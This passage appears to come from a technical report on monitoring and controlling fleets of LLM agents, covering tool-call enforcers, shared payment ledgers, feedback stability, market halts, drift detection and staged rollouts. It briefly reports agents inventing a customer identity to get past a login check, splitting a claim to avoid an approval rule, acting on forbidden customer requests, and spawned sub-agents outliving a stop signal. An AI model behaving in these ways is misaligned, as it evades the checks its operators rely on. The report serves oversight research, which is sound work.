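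Separate shields can also bring the whole system to a halt. Suppose two robots enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends, and each shield lets its robot use only half of the gap between them. The robots meet in the middle and stop. They are safe, but they can't go forward, and the ban on reversing that made the separate shields work also prevents them from backing out. They stay in this deadlock until somebody moves them. Both shields have worked correctly, so the fix has to be a rule that covers both robots, such as making the aisle one-way.

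### Enforcement for language-model agents

A shield can't list everything a language model might write, but most rules don't require it to. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks only the agent's tool calls. Its specification language has five main forms: Before, After, Seq (one call and then another), Forall and Exists. R1 would be a Before rule, requiring the agent to have looked up a claim and received the answer "approved" before making any payment that takes that claim above \$500.

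Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, the Z3 solver checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models it can go back to an earlier point in the half-written call, but with commercial models it has to request a whole new call. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error instead of acting.

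Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Agents running under it followed the rules in 100% of runs. In the table, a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Rule-following without Agent-C | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
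| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Some of the improvement probably comes from tasks that had scored zero because the agents broke a rule to complete them. The effect on attacks was larger. In 17 retail tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. With Qwen3-32B, enforcement raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

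*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses Z3, but starts from the written instructions that come with "skills", which are packages of guidance and scripts for agents. A language model drafts rules from those instructions in a small policy language, with forms such as "never", "only after" and "must be followed by". Rules can also require two steps to concern the same object, so that an approval for one claim doesn't cover another. If a call breaks a rule, the solver identifies that call.

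VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations in recorded runs and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec, which checks each action as the agent proposes it, caught 34 violations, and a language model that read the whole recorded run caught 48. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per recorded run, nearly all spent drafting the rules, which an operator could do in advance. The solver's check took 0.27 seconds.

Li and colleagues then ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills and confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. One skill set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after each failure. They reported this problem to Nvidia, which acknowledged it. The refund agents' resubmission rule also lacks a retry limit. These tests measured whether VIGIL would have blocked the right call, not whether the agent could still finish its task afterwards.

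The evidence on that question conflicts. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open-weight models on τ-bench with a checker that could reject their actions. The checker intervened in up to 94% of runs, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a rejection, they succeeded in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Many invented a customer's identity to get past the login rule. Checking also at least doubled the text the models processed.

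Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts on simulated customer-service tasks in seven fields. The contracts raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly refused from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests fell only from 91% to 90%. The median task took 0.135 seconds longer. When a contract blocks a call, it returns a message with the reason and the required next step, such as checking the policy first.

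The difference in design probably explains much of the gap. Sah and colleagues used the same language model as agent and checker, and after three rejections in a row the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so an agent that kept proposing unsafe actions could eventually get one through. Agent-C and the contracts rely on fixed logic, and Agent-C can look up whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer. The agents matter too, since the models in the verifier study were weak. Dantas and colleagues point out that the verifier study's central finding rests on that one study and needs replication.

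### What 100% conformance leaves out

Agent-C reaches 100% conformance by design, because its solver never lets through a call that breaks a rule. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether the rules are right or whether the agent completes its tasks. An empty set of rules would also score 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more than half of the airline tasks while conforming perfectly.

Agents can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose. R1 adds up the payments on each claim, so an agent that files a \$900 return as two claims of \$450 needs no approval. The retailer would have to rewrite R1 to add up the payments on each order instead.

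The facts a rule relies on can also be wrong. For the τ-bench tests, Kamath and colleagues gave the agents an extra tool to record that the customer had confirmed an action. The solver can check that the record exists, but not that the customer said yes. VIGIL missed a violation because a script did the forbidden step internally, so it didn't appear in any tool call. VIGIL also blocked a harmless change to one calendar entry because the model that drafted the rules had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes.

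### Gates for R1 and R2

R1 needs only a local gate, because each claim belongs to one agent. When a payment request arrives, the gate adds the amount to what the retailer has already paid on the claim. If the total is \$500 or less, the payment goes through. Otherwise the gate looks in the reviewers' own system for an approval that names the claim and covers the total. If there is none, it refuses the payment and tells the agent to escalate. The gate must handle requests for the same claim one at a time, or it could approve two \$300 payments sent at once because it checked each without counting the other.

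Putting the same gate on each of 200 agents would not enforce R2, because Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the data it looks up, and its lookups only read that data. In the earlier case of two simultaneous \$400 payments, each solver would read a total of \$600 and approve, so the agents would together break R2 even though each one conformed.

The retailer needs a shared ledger where an agent reserves part of the customer's allowance before paying. The ledger checks and reserves in one indivisible (or "atomic") operation, so no other request can slip in between. It grants a reservation of $x$ only if

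$$\text{paid today}+\text{reserved}+x\le 1000.$$

| Event | Paid today | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | \$600 | \$0 | \$400 |
| Agent A reserves \$400 | \$600 | \$400 | \$0 |
| Agent B asks for \$400 and is refused | \$600 | \$400 | \$0 |
| Agent A's payment goes through | \$1,000 | \$0 | \$0 |

The payment service accepts only payments with a reservation. Paying moves money from "reserved" to "paid" and leaves the sum of the two unchanged. Cancelling a reservation lowers the sum. Only a new reservation can raise it, and the ledger checks each one, so the customer can never receive more than \$1,000 in a day, whatever order the agents act in.

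If a payment times out, the money may already have left, so the ledger must keep the reservation until the payment service confirms whether it went through. Reservations still open at midnight have to count against the new day's limit, or a payment that goes through at 12:01 could push that day's total over it. An agent should get any approval it needs before it reserves money, because a \$900 reservation waiting in the review queue blocks the customer's other claims.

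Reservations can also produce a deadlock. Suppose a customer has \$600 of allowance left and makes two claims of \$500, each for two items at \$250. Two agents each reserve \$250 for the first item and then ask for another \$250, but only \$100 remains. If neither agent releases its reservation, neither claim gets paid before midnight, although the allowance would have covered either one. Reserving the whole claim at once prevents this.

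If the ledger goes down, the gate has to refuse all payments, or R2 no longer holds. But if the agents respond by escalating every claim, the reviewers receive 1,200 cases an hour and decide 120. The queue passes 40 in just over two minutes and reaches the tipping point of 80 in less than five. The gate would then have protected R2 but caused a violation of R3. The agents should instead hold their payments until the ledger is back.

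## Steering the whole system with feedback and pauses

The gates for R1 and R2 check one payment at a time. Gates of that kind cannot enforce R3, because the length of the queue depends on many escalations together. To keep the queue under 40 cases, the retailer has to measure it and keep adjusting something that affects it. If that fails, the retailer can pause part of the system.

### Feedback and delay

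In feedback control, an operator measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts a setting according to the difference. The gain is the size of the adjustment per unit of difference. The delay is the time between a change in the quantity and the resulting adjustment.

Suppose that during a surge the agents put escalated cases into a holding pool, and the retailer releases some of them to the reviewers every 10 minutes. The ten reviewers decide 20 cases in that time, so releasing 20 keeps the queue level. The target is a queue of 20 cases, and $e(t)$ is the queue's distance from the target at step $t$. At each step the retailer releases 20 cases minus $k$ times the distance it sees. If its figures are $d$ steps old, then

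$$e(t+1)=e(t)-k\,e(t-d).$$

With current figures ($d=0$), each step multiplies the distance by $1-k$, so it shrinks as long as $k$ is below 2. With older figures, trying solutions of the form $e(t)=z^t$ gives $z^{d+1}-z^d+k=0$, and the distance dies away only if every root of this equation has a size below 1. For $d=1$ the two roots multiply to $k$. Once $k$ exceeds 0.25 they are a complex pair of size $\sqrt{k}$, so $k$ must stay below 1. The general limit is

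$$k_{\max}=2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2},$$

which is about 0.62 for $d=2$.

| Age of the figures | Gain above which the queue overshoots its target | Gain above which the swings grow |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.15 | 0.62 |

A gain of 0.8 is therefore safe with figures that are 10 minutes old and unsafe with figures that are 20 minutes old. If the queue jumps from 20 cases to 30, it develops like this:

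| Age of the figures | Start | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min | 80 min | 100 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 22 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 16 |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 30 | 14 | 4 | 20 | 42 |

Each full swing is about half as large as the one before when the figures are 10 minutes old, but about twice as large when they are 20 minutes old. With the older figures, a disturbance of 10 cases breaks the limit of 40 in under two hours. The swings stop growing only when the queue is empty or there is nothing left to hold back.

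Averaging can add a delay that is easy to overlook. A dashboard that shows the average queue over the past hour is effectively half an hour behind, which lowers the limit on the gain to about 0.45. A very low gain is safe, but it can let the queue settle well above its target. If the reviewers each decide 11 cases an hour instead of 12, the queue gains an unplanned 1.7 cases per step and settles $1.7/k$ cases above the target, where the correction cancels the extra cases. That is about 6 cases with a gain of 0.3, but 17 with a gain of 0.1, which leaves the queue at 37. Engineers often remove this offset by adding a term that accumulates past errors, although that term can also cause oscillations.

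The retailer can also estimate the current queue from old figures, since it knows how many cases it has released in the meantime and roughly how many the reviewers have decided. This corrects for most of the delay if the assumed reviewing speed is right. If the reviewers actually decide 11 cases an hour, an estimate from 20-minute-old figures is off by about three cases.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey attempts to let a language model steer power grids, vehicles and networks of robots, and they translate the model's faults into terms control engineers already use. They treat the time the model takes to answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost message after which the system keeps the previous setting, and a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance whose size the analysis must bound. They recommend that the model act only as a slow supervisor, adjusting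 targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven stability does the fast work. They present their own stability argument as a template and call the lack of formal proofs the field's central open problem. In the refund example, a wrong target would matter much more than the model's delay, because a one-minute answer is short next to a 10-minute step.

### Which setting to adjust

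Holding cases back is one of several options. During a 12% surge, when the queue otherwise grows by 24 cases an hour before any resubmissions, they compare as follows:

| Adjustment | Effect on the queue | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back 24 cases an hour | Stops growing | Customers wait in the pool instead |
| Add reviewers | Two stop the growth; four shrink the queue by 24 an hour | Wages, and time for people to arrive |
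| End resubmission | Still grows by 24 an hour, but without copies; shrinks by 72 an hour once the surge ends | Nobody notices a lost message |
| Escalate 10% of claims instead of 12% | Stops growing | Agents decide 24 more cases an hour alone, some of them wrongly |

Only ending resubmission removes the cause of the runaway, so it should probably come first, along with a check for lost messages that doesn't create a second copy. It isn't enough by itself, because the reviewers would still be short of capacity.

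Escalating fewer cases is the adjustment that needs the most care. It works at once and costs no wages, so a controller that measures only the queue would tend to choose it. But if reviewers would have refused a quarter of those 24 cases, the agents now pay about six wrong refunds an hour while the queue gets shorter. R1 still sends every refund above \$500 to a reviewer. Holding cases back causes a milder form of the same problem, because R3 doesn't count customers in the pool. The retailer should therefore measure wrong refunds and total waiting time as well as the queue.

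Reviewers can also shorten a queue by reading less carefully. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking measures such as how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or get more reviewers.

### Field tests in traffic

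The best field evidence that feedback can calm a group of independent agents comes from attempts to smooth stop-and-go waves in traffic. The traffic models used in this work treat each driver as a simple rule, such as

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\alpha\,\frac{\Delta v_i}{h_i^2}+\beta\,\bigl[V(h_i)-v_i\bigr],$$

where $v_i$ is the speed of car $i$, $h_i$ its distance from the car ahead, and $\Delta v_i$ how much faster the car ahead is going. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The first term makes drivers match the speed of the car ahead, more strongly when it is close. The second pulls them towards a speed $V$ that suits the gap. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, simulated 22 cars on a ring with a combination of these two rules, and persistent waves appeared. Mathematical work on such models had also suggested that controlling a few cars could stabilise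 the rest.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with real cars on a 260-metre ring like the one later used for simulated language-model drivers. They controlled the speed of only one of the 21 or 22 cars. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that the drivers wouldn't smooth the waves themselves. Waves formed every time, and the researchers let them persist for at least 45 seconds before switching on the control.

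The strategy was to drive steadily at the average speed of the traffic. In the first experiment, a program held a speed chosen by an outside observer, blended it with the speed of the car ahead as the gap narrowed, and stopped if the gap became too small. In the second, a trained human followed the same strategy. In the third, a program estimated the average from the car's own recent speeds, so it needed no observer. All three damped the waves. Compared with the periods of stop-and-go traffic, the cars used up to 40% less fuel, and up to 15% more traffic got through.

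A trained person could do it, which suggests that the way of driving matters more than the automation. But there were only three sessions of 7 to 10 minutes, on a single lane where nobody could overtake, and the drivers' instructions encouraged traffic waves.

The test on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022 removed most of those restrictions. It put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic, and Piccoli described it as the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report on one of these vehicles, which drove on a 9.3-kilometre, four-lane stretch in the morning rush hour. They designed its controller using a traffic model. A central planner could also supply a target speed, after using a traffic flow model to predict how different speeds would spread out the congestion.

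The car calculated three accelerations and always used the lowest. One steered it towards the target speed, one anticipated the car ahead, and one kept it below the speed from which it could still stop safely:

$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{2|a_{\min}|\left(h-s_0+\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2|a_{l,\min}|}\right)}.$$

Here $h$ is the gap, $s_0$ a minimum distance, $v_{\text{lead}}$ the speed of the car ahead, and the two $a$ terms each car's hardest braking. Taking the lowest value means the controller never exceeds the safe speed to smooth traffic, provided the measurements are right. Several times during the test, the front sensor lost the car ahead. A controller that treats a lost signal as a large gap gets a dangerously high safe speed from this formula, so the team had to add rules for missing data that the ideal model didn't need.

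Roadside cameras recorded the surrounding traffic. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the controlled car, speed variance was half that in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and the waves returned after about 600 metres. If cars drive 20 metres apart, 600 metres of one lane hold about 30 of them, so smoothing a whole lane might take one controlled car in 30.

This result comes from one car on one morning. The traffic ahead of the car is a reasonable comparison, but the waves might have weakened at that point anyway. Hayat and colleagues expected smoother traffic to save fuel, but they measured only speed variance. The traffic behind one car also doesn't show how the fleet of 100 affected the road as a whole. The result is still encouraging for operators of other systems, because influencing a group doesn't require controlling every member. But refund agents don't follow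 one another as cars in a lane do, so slowing one agent among 20 would not slow the others.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have the longest experience with stopping automated agents that are out of control. On 6 May 2010, US stocks lost about \$1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and then recovered most of it. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. Their main finding was that an investor's automated selling had set off the crash (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*).

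The investor was a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shares against a fall. At 2:32 pm, on an already volatile day, it started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about \$4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The fund could instead have negotiated a single block trade or had a person manage the sale.

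The economics blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that under this rule, selling raised the volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to $m$ trades in the next minute, because fast traders pass it on to each other. The program then sells roughly $0.09\,m$ more contracts in response. Above about 11 trades, that number exceeds 1 and the selling accelerates by itself. The program applied its gain to the wrong measurement, since high volume is not a reliable sign of a liquid market, as the regulators concluded in a passage reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010).

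FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official chronology:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts; long-term sellers together sell a net 80,000, and long-term buyers take only about 50,000 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
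| After the pause | Selling eases, buyers return and prices begin to recover |
| 2:51 | The program stops, having sold into the rising market for several minutes |

The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on one seller. In a reply also reprinted by Misunderstood Finance, it noted that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. These percentages are a weak defence if the program was inflating the volume. Other automated traders also played a part. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites later research which found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

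CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing fits, and prices recovered even though the original program was still selling. But CME was praising its own safeguard, and nobody can say what would have happened without it. The pause also covered only one market. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, described how traders who profit from price differences carried the disruption to other venues within minutes, and some shares traded at absurd prices.

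### Market halts since 2010

The regulators published their findings that autumn and an advisory committee's recommendations in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*. US markets first introduced pauses for individual shares, then replaced them from 2013 with the limit up-limit down rule. For large companies' shares, it normally blocks trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every US exchange. A separate rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

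The market-wide halt triggered on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. This is consistent with halts calming a market, but there was no comparable market without halts to check this against.

The main argument against halts is that they can cause the fall they are meant to stop. A trader who planned to sell in the afternoon and sees the price approaching the threshold has a reason to sell before trading closes. If many do so, trading speeds up and the price reaches the threshold sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's stock market in January 2016 looks like an example. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On the rule's first day of trading, the market reached 7% within minutes of reopening from the pause. Three days later it closed within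 half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Bad economic news was also driving prices down, but the small gap between the two thresholds gave traders a strong reason to sell quickly.

Halts for single shares can interfere with each other, too. On 24 August 2015, US markets had more than 1,200 of them. Without current prices for a fund's holdings, traders couldn't price the fund, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

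### Trigger, duration and restart

During a pause in the refund example, agents would keep their escalated cases in the pool while the reviewers continued to decide cases. The trigger has to leave time for the pause to take effect. In the first phase of a surge, the queue grows by 0.4 cases a minute, so a trigger at 36 cases leaves 10 minutes before the queue reaches 40. Once copies are arriving, the queue grows by 2.8 cases a minute. If a pause then takes five minutes to arrange, the retailer has to trigger it by 66 cases to stay below the tipping point at 80. On ordinary days the queue almost never gets near 36, so false alarms would be rare. A market has no such clear gap between normal and dangerous conditions, because large price moves are often justified.

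A pause most easily goes wrong at the restart. Suppose the pause begins with 36 cases in the queue and lasts 15 minutes. The reviewers decide 30 cases in that time, and the queue falls to 6. Meanwhile, the agents have escalated another 36. If they submit them all at once, the queue jumps to 42, higher than before the pause and over the limit. The resubmission timers also have to stop during the pause, or the cases held longest will time out soon after the restart and be submitted twice.

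The retailer should therefore release held cases gradually, no faster than the reviewers can take them. But while the surge lasts, ten reviewers can't keep up with the new cases, so the pool never empties. With 14 reviewers, there is room for an extra 24 cases an hour, enough to clear the 36 held cases in an hour and a half. So a pause should last until whoever has to fix the problem has done so. Five seconds may be enough for trading programs that can revise their orders in milliseconds, but calling in four more reviewers takes longer. The threshold for restarting should also be well below the trigger, at 10 cases for example, so that the system doesn't switch on and off around one value.

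A pause has to reach every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may have started other agents to do part of its work, and that these can keep running after the first one stops. A stop signal should pass down to them automatically, and each should have a time limit in case the signal gets lost.

Reid and colleagues also advise keeping triggers secret in systems with several owners, so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy would weaken the magnet effect, at least until the agents learn to anticipate the control. Stock markets, by contrast, publish their thresholds, which lets honest participants plan for a halt and check that the operator applies the rule fairly.

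### Who has the authority to act

The retailer can pause its agents because it owns them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases by how much common governance the agents have.

When one organisation operates the whole system, it can change any setting and stop any agent. It still has to give somebody on duty the authority to do so, since a reviewer who can only approve or refuse cases can't stop a runaway queue. The operator may also control less of the system than it thinks. If customers use their own AI agents to file claims and resubmit them whenever an answer is slow, the retailer can limit how many claims it accepts but can't change how long those agents wait before filing again.

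When several organisations run agents under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. Suppose ten retailers share one pool of reviewers. A retailer that stops resubmitting cases helps the other nine, but its own cases may then wait behind their resubmitted copies. Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail here, so the shared system has to enforce the limits. It can first slow all submissions and then pause them. The organisations have to agree in advance who can trigger a pause and how to handle disputes about it. US share trading works roughly this way, with one set of halt rules for competing exchanges.

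In open environments, agents from unknown owners meet on public infrastructure, and nobody can stop them all. A failure can spread through shared tools, identity services and marketplaces that belong to different operators, and halting only one of these may move the failure elsewhere, as happened in 2010. Reid and colleagues find no standards body that has brought the operators together, and they say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business to stop a cascade. For now, an organisation can put hard limits on its own agents, such as a maximum number of actions per minute or a total budget. These limits do less to protect the organisation from outside agents than to protect others from its own.

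### Slowing down adaptation

Some proposals would limit how quickly agents react to each other. Reid and colleagues include among their controls a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, which gives people more time to step in. However, delay can also destabilise a system. In the queue calculation with a gain of 0.8, an extra 10 minutes of delay made swings grow instead of shrink. A compulsory delay is likely to calm a market only if agents also act less often or less strongly, and a regulator should simulate the delay before imposing it.

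Hammond and colleagues suggest that when a system leaves its safe range, regulators could require it to pause or require its agents to return to their earlier strategies. For the most important systems, they would consider limits on the size and frequency of learning updates, rules on whether models update at the same time, and caps on the number of interacting agents, possibly through a charge that rises with congestion. They report no tests of these options.

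The two review desks from the earlier example show why staggered updates could help. When all the agents adjusted their choice of desk every day with a reaction strength of 12, each update multiplied a small imbalance by $1-0.21\times 12=-1.52$, so the imbalance switched to the other desk and grew. If a random half of the agents adjusts each day, the average correction is half as large and the factor becomes $1-0.5\times 2.52=-0.26$. The imbalance then shrinks by about three quarters a day, even though each agent reacts as strongly as before when it updates. But each agent now updates only every other day on average, so the group responds more slowly when a desk loses a reviewer.

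## Recalibrating when the agents or their surroundings change

The 4% escalation rate, the 12 decisions an hour and the tipping point at 80 cases describe the refund system as it was when the retailer measured it. A new model version, an extra line in the prompt or a new product range can make any of these figures wrong. Such a change is called drift. The retailer can plan for the changes it makes itself, but it has to detect the rest.

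### What each kind of change calls for

How much to redo after a change depends on which parts of the calibration the change could invalidate. Rerunning a few checks takes hours, refitting the simulation takes days, and going back to a pilot takes weeks.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The escalation rate | Rerun recorded claims; refit if the rate has moved |
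| Model version | The escalation rate, and which mistakes the agents make together | Refit, then return to a pilot |
| Tool | The gates for R1 and R2, and the timing of payments | Rerun the sandbox tests; return to a pilot if the tool moves money |
| Number of agents | The reviewers' load and the tipping point | Rerun the simulation with the new number, then add agents in steps |
| Users | The mix of claims | Refit on recent records |
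| Counterparties' agents | How often claims arrive, and what happens when an answer is slow | Refit on recent traffic; return to a pilot if those agents react to the retailer's |

Adding agents can overload the reviewers even if no single agent changes. With 400 agents instead of 200, the reviewers get 96 cases an hour on an ordinary day and can still decide 120. But once the wait reaches 20 minutes, the agents submit every case twice and arrivals rise to 192 an hour. The tipping point therefore drops from 80 waiting cases to 40, which is the limit in R3.

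A calibration can also go out of date while the model stays the same, if its prompt or its users change. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates in OpenAI's models over time and found that the rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI had also updated the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the researchers can't tell how much of the variation came from the instructions and how much from users.

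Counterparties' agents are the hardest case because the retailer doesn't control them. For example, a popular shopping assistant might start filing refund claims and refiling them if it gets no reply within ten minutes. The retailer can't test that assistant in its sandbox, may never be told that it has changed, and will see only the effect in its own log.

### Detecting drift with a running sum

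On an ordinary day the agents escalate 48 cases an hour, with a standard deviation of about 6.9. A slow rise is hard to spot in figures that vary this much, but the small excesses add up. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total of them. If $x_t$ is the number of escalations in hour $t$, then

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{x_t-48}{6.9}-0.5\right),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes 5. The allowance of 0.5 drains the sum in ordinary hours. The maximum keeps it from going below zero, so a quiet night can't hide a bad morning.

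Suppose the escalation rate rises from 4% to 6% of claims, or 72 an hour. Ignoring noise, each hour adds 3.0 to the sum, which passes 5 in the second hour. A rise to 54 an hour adds only 0.37 per hour, so the sum takes 14 hours to pass 5. A simpler alarm, triggered by any hour with at least 69 escalations, would take about 40 hours on average to catch the rise to 54 and would raise more false alarms.

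The choice of threshold trades speed against false alarms:

| Alarm threshold | Hours to flag a rise to 72 | Hours to flag a rise to 54 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 11 | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | 5 weeks |
| 6 | 3 | 17 | 3 months |
| 8 | 3 | 22 | 2 years |

The last column assumes that the agents escalate claims independently, which is optimistic for 200 agents that share a model. If the true standard deviation is 10, the threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every three or four days. The retailer should therefore estimate the standard deviation from its own hourly records, and compare each hour with the normal level for that time of day and day of the week.

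False alarms do little harm here if an alarm only leads somebody to rerun a few checks and read the list of recent changes, but they would be much more disruptive if each one paused the agents.

A second sum should track falls in the escalation rate, which shorten the queue but leave the agents to decide claims they should have escalated. Neither sum will detect a problem if the agents still escalate 48 claims an hour but choose the wrong ones. The retailer can check for this by running a few hundred recorded claims with known answers through the agents every night.

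### Feeding live data into a model

A drift alarm shows that an old figure is wrong, but the operator also needs to know what will happen next. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues built a model that runs alongside a fleet of delivery drones and estimates at any point in the mission how likely the fleet is to finish its deliveries.

A program reads each drone's position, battery level and current task, along with the list of parcels still to deliver. It uses these to write a new Markov chain, in which drones move between ring-shaped zones around the hub, lose charge and occasionally fail at set rates, and passes the chain to PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities for such models. With five parcels, the model has about 1,100 states for one drone and 12 billion for five. The exact calculation took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five. Statistical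 model checking gave an estimate for four drones within a second, and in 100 trials for each fleet size its estimates were never more than 2% from the exact answer. An operator can therefore estimate how an extra drone would affect the mission before sending it.

The "real" fleet in this study was another simulator. The model updated its starting point with the current battery levels but kept its original rates for how fast batteries drain and how often drones fail. Gu and colleagues suggest updating these rates during operation as a later step.

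The refund queue shows why that step matters. Suppose 30 cases are waiting and a 12% surge has begun, but the model is still set to 4%. It predicts that the queue will be empty in 25 minutes, when the queue will actually have grown to 40 cases.

The simplest way to keep a rate current is a weighted average of the old estimate and the newest figure,

$$\hat\lambda_t=(1-w)\,\hat\lambda_{t-1}+w\,x_t.$$

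With $w=0.1$, noise moves the estimate by only about 1.6 cases an hour, but after the first hour of a surge the estimate has risen from 48 to 58, while the true rate is 144. With $w=0.5$, the estimate reaches 96 in that hour but is about two and a half times as noisy.

A particle filter similarly updates a whole simulation by running many copies with different parameters, dropping those that match the latest data badly and duplicating the rest. In a 2020 test on a simulated crowd, the number of copies needed grew exponentially with the number of pedestrians, so for 200 agents the retailer would do better to update a few totals.

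Recalibrating also involves choosing how far back the data should go. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the newest ones might have given better predictions. The retailer could use last month's records for ordinary rates and several years' records for faulty batches, which are too rare to show up in a month.

Continuous updating can hide gradual change. If the hourly number of escalations rises by one each week, the model adjusts to the increase, every new week looks normal, and a CUSUM test that uses the updated average never raises an alarm. The test should keep using 48 as its baseline until somebody has reviewed the change and accepted a new one.

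### Updating in stages and going back

A rented model can change without any action by the retailer. If the agents request it by a general name, the provider decides which version they get. Pinning the model means requesting one exact version. The retailer should also pin the prompt, tools and harness, so that it can restore a combination it has tested. Pinning lets the retailer choose when to recalibrate, but it will still have to do so because providers eventually retire old versions.

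When it does update, it can start with 20 of the 200 agents and assign claims at random between them and the other 180. The 20 agents handle 960 claims in a shift, which is enough to detect a rise in their escalation rate from 4% to 6% about four times in five. Detecting a rise to 4.5% as reliably takes about five days.

Updating all the agents at once removes the comparison group. If escalations then rise, the cause may be the new version or a faulty kettle that went on sale the same week. With 180 agents still on the old version, a faulty kettle would raise the escalation rate in both groups.

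Both groups share the same reviewers, which limits the comparison. If the new agents escalate too much, everyone's cases wait longer, so waiting times don't differ between the groups. A small stage can also add too few cases to overload the reviewers. Suppose the new version escalates 12% of claims. With 20 new agents, the reviewers get 58 cases an hour, and they can keep up until 150 agents have the new version, so the queue would look healthy through three-quarters of the rollout. To predict the overload, the retailer has to put the measured 12% into its simulation.

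Rolling back to the old version doesn't always undo the damage. If all 200 agents switch at once to escalating 12% of cases, the queue passes the tipping point of 80 after a little over two hours. Resubmissions then keep it growing even if the escalation rate returns to 4%, so a rollback after that point must also remove the duplicate cases and stop the resubmission timers.

### The Waymo blackout

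Waymo's robotaxis outgrew one of their settings during a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. By Waymo's account, confirmation checks with remote staff had worked in smaller outages, but they created a backlog as the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars across several cities by then, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

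The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. Together with Waymo's own filing, it gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation where the outage began and have to move a robotaxi that is blocking traffic |
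| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings are losing power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
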